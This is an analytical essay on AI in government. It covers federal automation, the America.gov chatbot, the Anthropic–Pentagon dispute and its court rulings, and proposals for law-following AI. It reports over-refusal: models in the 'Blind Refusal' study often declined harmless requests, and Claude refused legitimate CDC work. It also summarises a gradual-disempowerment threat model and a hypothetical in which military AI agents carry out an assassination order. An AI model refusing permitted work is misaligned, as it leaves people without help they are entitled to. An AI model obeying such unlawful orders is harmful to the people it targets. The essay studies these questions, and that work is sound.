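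The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, has cut far more labour than it plans to automate. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the agency announced plans in April to automate one million hours of work a year, after cutting nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024. At 2,080 hours a year for a full-time federal job, this is equivalent to about 480 jobs. The agency had roughly 12,000 employees before the cuts, so it lost nearly 5,000. If the plan succeeds, it will replace about a tenth of the lost labour.

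Agencies are adopting AI quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The General Services Administration now offers every agency chatbots, coding tools and document summaries at no cost through a platform called USAi. Most such tools help employees write or search, which is much less risky than deciding who gets a benefit. The danger grows if the remaining employees have so many cases that they approve whatever the software suggests.

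On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services so that people don't have to search about 29,000 government websites. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and Trump ordered officials to make it the single point of entry for the services it covers, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. This could help many people, because few citizens know which agency handles their problem. Answers include links to the official pages, so users can check them.

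A wrong answer from America.gov could be harder to challenge than a Robodebt letter. If the chatbot tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may never apply. No agency will have refused her, so she will have no decision to appeal and no record that anything went wrong. Millions of people could get the same wrong answer before anyone noticed.

The site's privacy promises will also become harder to keep. It doesn't require a login or save conversations, though it may keep some answers for up to two hours, according to Mint's *America.gov launch*. But people will have to identify themselves when they use it to enrol in Medicare or apply for a passport. The government plans to add such services in 2027, according to Mint, though the White House promised them for later in 2026 in a fact sheet described in MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform*. Officials are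 also due to connect the site to Login.gov, the government's identity service. One system might eventually hold a person's questions about illness, debt and immigration alongside their name.

Other governments give software more influence over decisions. Britain's welfare department uses machine learning to look for fraud in applications for advance payments. An internal analysis that campaigners obtained in 2024 found that the system selected people for investigation at different rates depending on age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials make the final decision, but fraud in groups the system rarely selects is rarely caught, so the records can make the bias look justified.

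Australia still has this problem three years after the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, criticised a tool that determines how much home care elderly people receive. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, the tool often underestimates their needs, and the government doesn't let human assessors correct its results, even though they are trained to judge those needs.

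### What citizens gain from automation

Human administration can be very unfair too. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum decisions, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. A good automated system would treat similar applicants alike. It could also be consistently wrong, but if outsiders can test the system, consistent errors are easier to detect and correct than arbitrary differences among dozens of judges.

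Automation can also prevent disputes like those Robodebt created. Australian employers' payroll software now reports wages to the government each payday, and the welfare agency uses the reports to fill in recipients' income forms. The agency no longer has to guess someone's fortnightly earnings from an annual total. In Estonia, parents often receive family benefits without applying, because officials already have the birth record. Both governments collect a lot of personal data to do this, but they use it to pay people correctly, and mistakes are easier to fix before a payment is made.

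It's less clear how much time AI saves officials. The British government gave an AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and by their own estimates it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its part of the trial separately and found no good evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. The tools have improved since then, but a government that cuts staff before it sees productivity gains puts people's benefits at risk.

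### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that many individually sensible decisions to use AI could together leave people with little influence over their own societies. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, customers and audiences. The paper warns that AI could replace people in these roles.

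Kulveit and his co-authors expect the loss of human control in one area to worsen the losses in others. If companies earn more by relying on AI, they can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour its use. If people get their news and companionship from AI systems, they may become less able to organise against those rules. A country or company that limits its use of AI will fall behind competitors that don't, so even leaders who see the danger may continue. Kulveit and his co-authors think the process could end with a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI ever rebelled.

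Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user wants. People could ask their AI systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. The objection is serious because earlier generations who lost power to institutions had no expert adviser on their side. But an AI system that does what its user wants may not protect other people. Robodebt's software did what the department had designed it to do, and the people who needed protection were not its users. Even excellent AI advice might not help citizens if every country fears falling behind the others.

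Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most no longer work, but politicians in democracies treat them carefully because they vote. Children and severely disabled people also have rights that don't depend on their usefulness to the economy. So institutions can continue to serve people they don't need, at least while elections work. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves and would object if a government stopped counting their parents' votes. No country has yet tried to sustain a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed, so neither side can point to a real example.

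The two scandals fit both views. The Australian government had little economic need for the people it pursued, and it treated them badly for years. But courts, lawyers and journalists stopped the scheme in the end, and the victims' economic value had nothing to do with it. Whether these checks could keep up with hundreds of automated schemes at once is a harder question. (Some leaders might also replace officials on purpose, to be rid of people who could refuse orders.)

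### AI-assisted public deliberation

AI might also strengthen the formal ways citizens influence governments. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people discuss a policy and make recommendations, usually has only 50 to 200 members because it needs rooms, trained facilitators and payments for those who attend. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that language models could let many thousands of people take part in such discussions. A model could prompt participants to reflect before they post, summarise their contributions and keep the discussion civil. They would not use AI proxies to vote on people's behalf, because they want people to decide for themselves.

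There is some experimental evidence that this can work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement it predicted the whole group would support, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a professional mediator. The groups also met only briefly and had no real decision to make.

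In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), people who disagreed about gun control messaged each other, and an AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase the messages. The suggestions made conversation partners feel better understood, and nobody's views on guns changed noticeably. The lack of change in views is reassuring because language models can be very persuasive when instructed to persuade.

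Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to leave minority views out of summaries and to flatter users. A biased summary of 50,000 comments would be hard to detect, because the summary is meant to save people from reading them. A government that wanted a particular answer could choose a model and write instructions to produce it, then claim that the public agreed. Independent researchers would need access to the original comments to check the summary.

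Taiwan has connected such a process to a law. In 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, inviting people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. About 450 people then met in small online groups, with software to manage the discussion. They strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers, and a few months later the legislature passed a law requiring it. This was an easy test because few people defend fraudulent advertisements. A government would give up more power if it agreed to consult the public this way about its own use of AI.

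## Can an AI company limit what a government does with its systems?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to help it adopt AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, models for national security work. The companies that supplied Claude to the military agreed to a usage policy, which listed prohibited uses and was looser than the policy for the public. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

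The Pentagon didn't treat these two exclusions as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for AI tools. Officials wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets a government customer use an AI system for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in every AI contract, so the disagreement now affected much more than GenAI.mil.

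Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The first objection is a manufacturer's warning about the limits of its product, so it will no longer apply if Claude becomes reliable enough. But the objection to surveillance is a judgment about what a democracy should allow, and it becomes more pressing as the models improve.

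Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

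At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

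### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge those actions in different courts. It sued in California over the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and over Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Congress requires challenges to actions under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks, which doesn't cover a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But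 undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government then argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum cited its conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk. Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days earlier and kept negotiating afterwards. This inference is good but not conclusive, since a commander can badly need a product and still worry that its maker will withhold it. The judge asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President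 would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban military suppliers from all business with Anthropic. Lin also found that Hegseth had told Congress milder measures were unavailable but had not discussed any.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 applies to "any person", not only an adversary, who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or manipulate its function. In the ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He therefore saw manipulation as a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon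 in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The two courts' findings about the government's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials acted because Anthropic had criticised them. The D.C. majority found no causal connection between the criticism and the exclusion, and concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Formally, both rulings can stand because they concern different government actions, though the same officials took all of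 these actions within a week. Lin's case also included Trump's order to agencies with no role in defence.

The judges also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no reason the Pentagon couldn't have let Anthropic respond first. The D.C. majority accepted that the Pentagon had to move fast, noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation. They weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

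Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, but a "not" seems to be missing.)

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is defensible. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in the older law, and courts usually assume that such a change matters. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words support the opposite reading.

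The ruling creates a practical difficulty because every software company decides what its product will and won't do. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider becomes a supply chain risk for saying it will cut off a government that doesn't pay its bills. An agency head must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This requirement is a real limit only if judges check the reasons behind the finding.

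Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, and news outlets had reported no decision by early December.

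### The Pentagon's case

Voters choose a president and a Congress, Congress makes the laws, and the armed forces act within them. If a supplier such as Anthropic can forbid something the law allows, an unelected private company has a say in defence policy that voters never gave it. People who like Anthropic's two exclusions may hate those of another company, which might forbid the government to use its AI to defend a particular ally, audit rich taxpayers or investigate the AI industry.

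Commanders also need to know that their systems will work. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin found no other evidence that the company wanted a part in operational decisions, and Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession. It was still a poor one, because the crew of an air-defence battery may have only a minute to decide whether to let software fire at incoming missiles by itself, which is too little time to call the company.

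An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and nobody at Anthropic tried to stop anything. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless thought the episode had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as they needed.

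Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, states the government's position reasonably. Thayer, whose America First Policy Institute is close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a vendor sells the military an AI system it depends on and then reserves control over lawful uses.

This is a good argument for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument also gives some support to excluding Anthropic as a subcontractor, because another company could sell the Pentagon a product built on Claude, with the same restrictions. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors. Neither point comes close to justifying Hegseth's attempt to stop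 a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

Michael has since described the exclusions as broader than they were. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he told CNBC that the company forbids using its software for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, which welcomed the ruling against Anthropic, lists weapons development among the uses the company had permitted.

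### The case for letting suppliers refuse

A company that sells to the government doesn't have to sell everything the government wants. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer barred the sale of its products for use in executions, which were lawful in many US states. The decision annoyed supporters of the death penalty, but no state claimed that Pfizer had become a threat to public safety. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell its product for two uses, and could not veto anything the military did with other companies' products.

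The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic's supporters can argue that the exclusions would then barely restrict the Pentagon, which makes its fierce resistance odd. Critics can argue that Anthropic gave up a large customer to prevent something nobody was planning. But intentions change, and a contract can outlast the officials who sign it, so a limit matters most if a future secretary does want to conduct mass surveillance.

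A promise to obey the law also leaves open who decides what the law allows. In practice the executive's own lawyers usually decide, at least at first. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public learned of it only in 2005. An all-lawful-uses clause would have let the government use a supplier's AI in such a programme until a court ruled otherwise, while a plain ban on mass surveillance would have prohibited that use even if government lawyers had approved it.

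The punishment probably matters more to democracy than the lost contract. Officials learn from how the government treats a colleague who refuses an order and resigns. Lin pointed out that a public example deters others, in this case AI companies and defence contractors. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and a partner replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

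These are the company's own estimates, and the worst of them didn't come true. Lin suspended the broader measures in March, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. A company that rich can afford to lose a customer and pay for two lawsuits. A smaller supplier given the same ultimatum would very likely have signed within days.

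Many people with no stake in Anthropic's revenue supported it in briefs in the D.C. case. They included former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Only one outsider's brief, Thayer's, supported the government. The Pentagon still won, but the retired officers' support for Anthropic shows that people who know what commanders need can object to how the Pentagon tried to get it.

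### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It published some of the terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not let them direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that nobody may intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

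OpenAI's contract limits weapons use by referring to laws and Pentagon policies, so it would seem to permit more if the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control. OpenAI maintains that the terms refer to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen them. A court might agree, but neither party is likely to take the question to court. Anthropic's exclusion didn't depend on laws or policies that could change, which made it firmer and also harder for the Pentagon to accept.

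OpenAI also relies on safeguards other than wording. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems in place and cleared employees involved. This could let it see what the customer is doing, which Anthropic couldn't. According to Lin's order, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But he was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, and neither OpenAI's critics nor its supporters can check the arrangement on the classified network.

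Google went further towards the Pentagon's position, according to press reports in April 2026 that its classified agreement allows any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly says the AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also reportedly help the government adjust the AI's safety filters on request. If the reports are right, the surveillance language is closer to a hope than a restriction. xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems in February. Anthropic was not among the eight companies that reached agreements in May for the Pentagon's classified networks.

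### Limits that the supplier can't enforce

Even while Anthropic's exclusions were in force, they depended heavily on the Pentagon's honesty. The military's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", in Lin's words. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off or see the prompts that military users typed into it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an office had used Claude to sort through Americans' messages, the company would probably have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

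This helped Anthropic in court, because a company that can't access the model can't sabotage an operation. It also made the safeguard weaker than either side's rhetoric suggested. Hegseth called the exclusions an attempt to "seize veto power" over operations, but Anthropic had no way to block an operation that violated them, or even to know that one had.

Instead of monitoring the customer, a company can try to train its limits into the model. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, its name for a model specification. But the version published in January 2026 covers its mainline models for general access, and the company acknowledged that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. An outsider therefore can't tell from the constitution how a government model would respond to the same request. There are good reasons for some differences. A public health agency has to ask about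 dangerous germs, for example, but in 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. Still, the public can't judge the constitution as a safeguard without knowing which parts of it apply to government models.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes training a legal risk. The majority counted the restrictions built into Claude as manipulation of its function. On that reasoning, the Pentagon might also exclude a model for being trained to refuse unlawful orders, if officials were unsure it would tell them from lawful ones. The majority didn't decide such a case, and a court might well treat it differently. But a developer who wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer now has a reason to train its models to refuse less often, even where refusing would be useful.

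### When the customer can go elsewhere

Anthropic's basic weakness was that the government could use another supplier. Hegseth told the company in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from". A leader who needs 100 officials to carry out an order can fail because one refuses, but a leader who needs one AI supplier fails only if every suitable supplier refuses. If there are eight, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9 to the power of eight, or about 43 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance of refusing, it is less than half a percent.

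These invented figures overstate how many suppliers the government can choose from, since only a few companies make the best models and some of the eight mainly sell chips or computing power. With three suitable suppliers, each with a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse rises to about 73 percent. Refusals also aren't independent, because companies watch each other, and after February they had a warning.

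Replacing a supplier also takes time. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and US forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic then built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and officials who had called the company a danger to national security were soon discussing how to use the model. News reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. So a supplier has more bargaining power when it is well ahead of its rivals, but such a lead may last only months.

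Suppliers could strengthen their position by agreeing to exclude the same uses. Competition law might forbid such an agreement, and it would make the Pentagon's democratic objection much stronger, because a few companies acting together could stop an elected government from doing something lawful. The government could still turn to an open-weight model or try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act. Trump's June memorandum against supplier restrictions also pushes new contracts away from such exclusions.

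Pfizer's ban on the use of its drugs in executions is a fair guide to how much a supplier can achieve. States that couldn't get the usual drugs delayed executions, looked for other sources and changed their methods. In 2024 Alabama became the first to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas. The manufacturers drew more attention to executions but didn't end them. Anthropic hasn't stopped the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Its refusal did force officials to argue for all lawful uses in public and in court, where they had to produce their emails and their four-page memorandum. OpenAI probably wouldn't have added its language on surveillance without the controversy.

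A complete victory in court for Anthropic wouldn't bring the exclusions back, because Lin has already said that the Pentagon needn't buy Claude. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined a brief defending Anthropic's freedom of speech, but it also sensibly argues that Congress should set the limits and that people's privacy shouldn't depend on negotiations between a few executives and officials. Anthropic's contractual ban on mass surveillance ended when the Pentagon changed suppliers, whereas the same ban in a statute would also have applied to OpenAI, Google, xAI and any model the government built for itself.

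## Can AI systems be built to refuse unlawful orders?

A ban on mass surveillance, whether in a contract or a statute, works only if someone notices when an official breaks it. Developers could also try to build the AI to refuse an official's request for such surveillance. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require this kind of refusal from AI agents, above all in government. A law-following AI is loyal to the person it serves but won't break the law for them.

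They call the alternative an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing in several swing states secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey this order. The president might hope to escape prosecution because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have absolute immunity for some official acts. Lawyers disagree about whether that would cover an assassination. If she doesn't fear the courts and needs no soldiers, the design of the agents is almost the only thing that could stop her.

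### Duties without rights

US law mostly controls AI by holding the people who make or use it responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep that liability, but they think it is weakest in government, where officials and agencies have broad immunity from lawsuits. In their example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding his medicine, which ruins his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a civil-rights statute. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing by deceiving the staff, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the staff made an innocent mistake, and the state may be immune.

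They therefore want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. An AI agent can have duties because it can read a law, work out whether an action would break it, and refrain if it would. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Many crimes depend on what a person intended, and it's disputed whether AI systems intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intent from what they say and do, and could infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions, behaviour and written reasoning. The dispute matters even less for refusing orders, because the agent only has to recognise that an act would be illegal if a person did it.

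Courts can't jail an AI system, so in practice the duty to refuse unlawful orders would fall on whoever builds or uses it. The main proposal would require a government agency to show by testing that an AI agent reliably follows the law before giving it work such as policing or intelligence. The FBI similarly doesn't generally hire convicted felons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the test should include cases where users tell the agent to break the law.

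### How an AI would judge an order

Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each law into code, which doesn't work for words like "reasonable". Language models can read the law as written. A law-following agent would find the laws that apply to an order, check whether they had changed, apply them to the facts and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. It could treat some laws as more important than others, and O'Keefe and colleagues care most about constitutional law, the core of criminal law and the basic rules against injuring people.

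They leave open what the agent should do when the law is unclear. An agent that refused whenever it had any doubt would be useless, so they accept that it might sometimes do something that turns out to be illegal. A sensible rule would depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. The agent might approve a building permit of doubtful legality but refuse to carry out a doubtful detention order until a judge had ruled on it.

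It's hardest to say what the agent should do in a constitutional crisis. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, suggests that military AI could follow its best reading of the law or stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. But Davidson's account of coups suggests that standing aside could help the plotters.

More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus. Law-following AI is still a research programme, and no government requires it.

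### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the February 2025 version of its model specification, the Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models to comply with applicable laws. Later that year it added several "red-line principles". Under these, nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI says it won't allow anyone to use them to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. The principles cover many of the steps a leader might take to seize power, but OpenAI gave its models no general test for deciding whether a gain in power is legitimate.

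Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is more explicit. It says Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The company shares Forethought's worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts and voters can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic also absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

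The difference between legality and legitimacy would matter if a legislature lawfully voted to postpone elections indefinitely. A model that only checked legality might help carry it out. Under Anthropic's approach, the model should detect that voters could no longer remove the government. But judgments of legitimacy are harder to predict than those of legality, and a government can't appeal against them.

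Both companies want their models to do little beyond refusing. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing, and Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. This is reasonable while models still misread situations, since a false accusation could ruin an innocent person. It also means that if one AI refuses an official's order, the official can try another AI without the first one reporting the attempt to outsiders.

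### An order to audit protest organisers

Suppose a White House aide tells an AI system at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to list people who organised recent protests so that the agency can audit them.

The order is illegal. A 1998 statute makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement.

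The case is less clear if the order comes from a manager inside the tax agency. The 1998 statute doesn't cover him, and he can claim that the list is for law enforcement. Some of the organisers may owe tax. Auditing them because they protested would still be unconstitutional, but that motive is very hard to prove. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of David Wayte, who had publicly refused to register for the draft. The government had prosecuted only people who reported themselves or were reported by others, and most of them were vocal opponents of the draft. The Court held that this didn't show that the government had chosen Wayte because of his protest.

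Automation could also open a gap in the 1998 statute. The ban covers requests to an "officer or employee" of the IRS, and an AI system is neither. A court might well decide that the aide had indirectly asked the people who run the system. But the statute also requires employees to report such requests to an inspector general, and a request that only the software received might go unreported. O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing a legal duty on the AI itself, which would help close this gap.

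Under OpenAI's specification, the model should refuse the aide because the order is illegal and tax audits of protesters are a form of persecution. Under Anthropic's, Claude should refuse because the aide is using state power to punish critics. Both refusals depend on the model knowing what the list is for. The aide could ask for the organisers' names "to plan crowd safety", and later have a different copy of the model check a list of taxpayers for errors. Neither copy would have good reason to refuse. A tax agency could make this harder by designing its audit system to select tax returns by their contents and to reject lists of names from outside.

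Human civil servants have more protection than an AI when they refuse an order, but they also have more to lose. Since 2017, federal law has protected employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. But O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how far this right extends, and an employee who misjudges the law can lose their job.

In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to congressional investigators. But from 1969 to 1973, staff in one IRS unit kept files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many of them chosen for their politics.

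Walters refused, kept the evidence, and took the matter to someone with authority. An AI that only refused would leave out the last two steps, but an agency could give it an approved way to take them, such as reporting directly to the inspector general.

### Rules and legitimacy

Most experiments on refusal test whether models decline dangerous requests. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models can tell which rules deserve obedience in *Blind Refusal*. They used a language model to write 1,290 informal requests from users who wanted to get around a rule. Some of the rules were fair, for comparison. In the other cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable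 person might defend the rule, and two human reviewers each approved 98 percent of a sample of 200.

Pattison and colleagues gave the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model judged the answers without being told which model had written each one. When the rule didn't deserve obedience, the models failed to help 75.4 percent of the time. That figure includes both flat refusals and sympathetic answers that suggested, for example, a legal alternative. Many of the requests required knowledge that other people could use to do harm, but the models also declined 59.6 percent of the requests that didn't. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then declined anyway.

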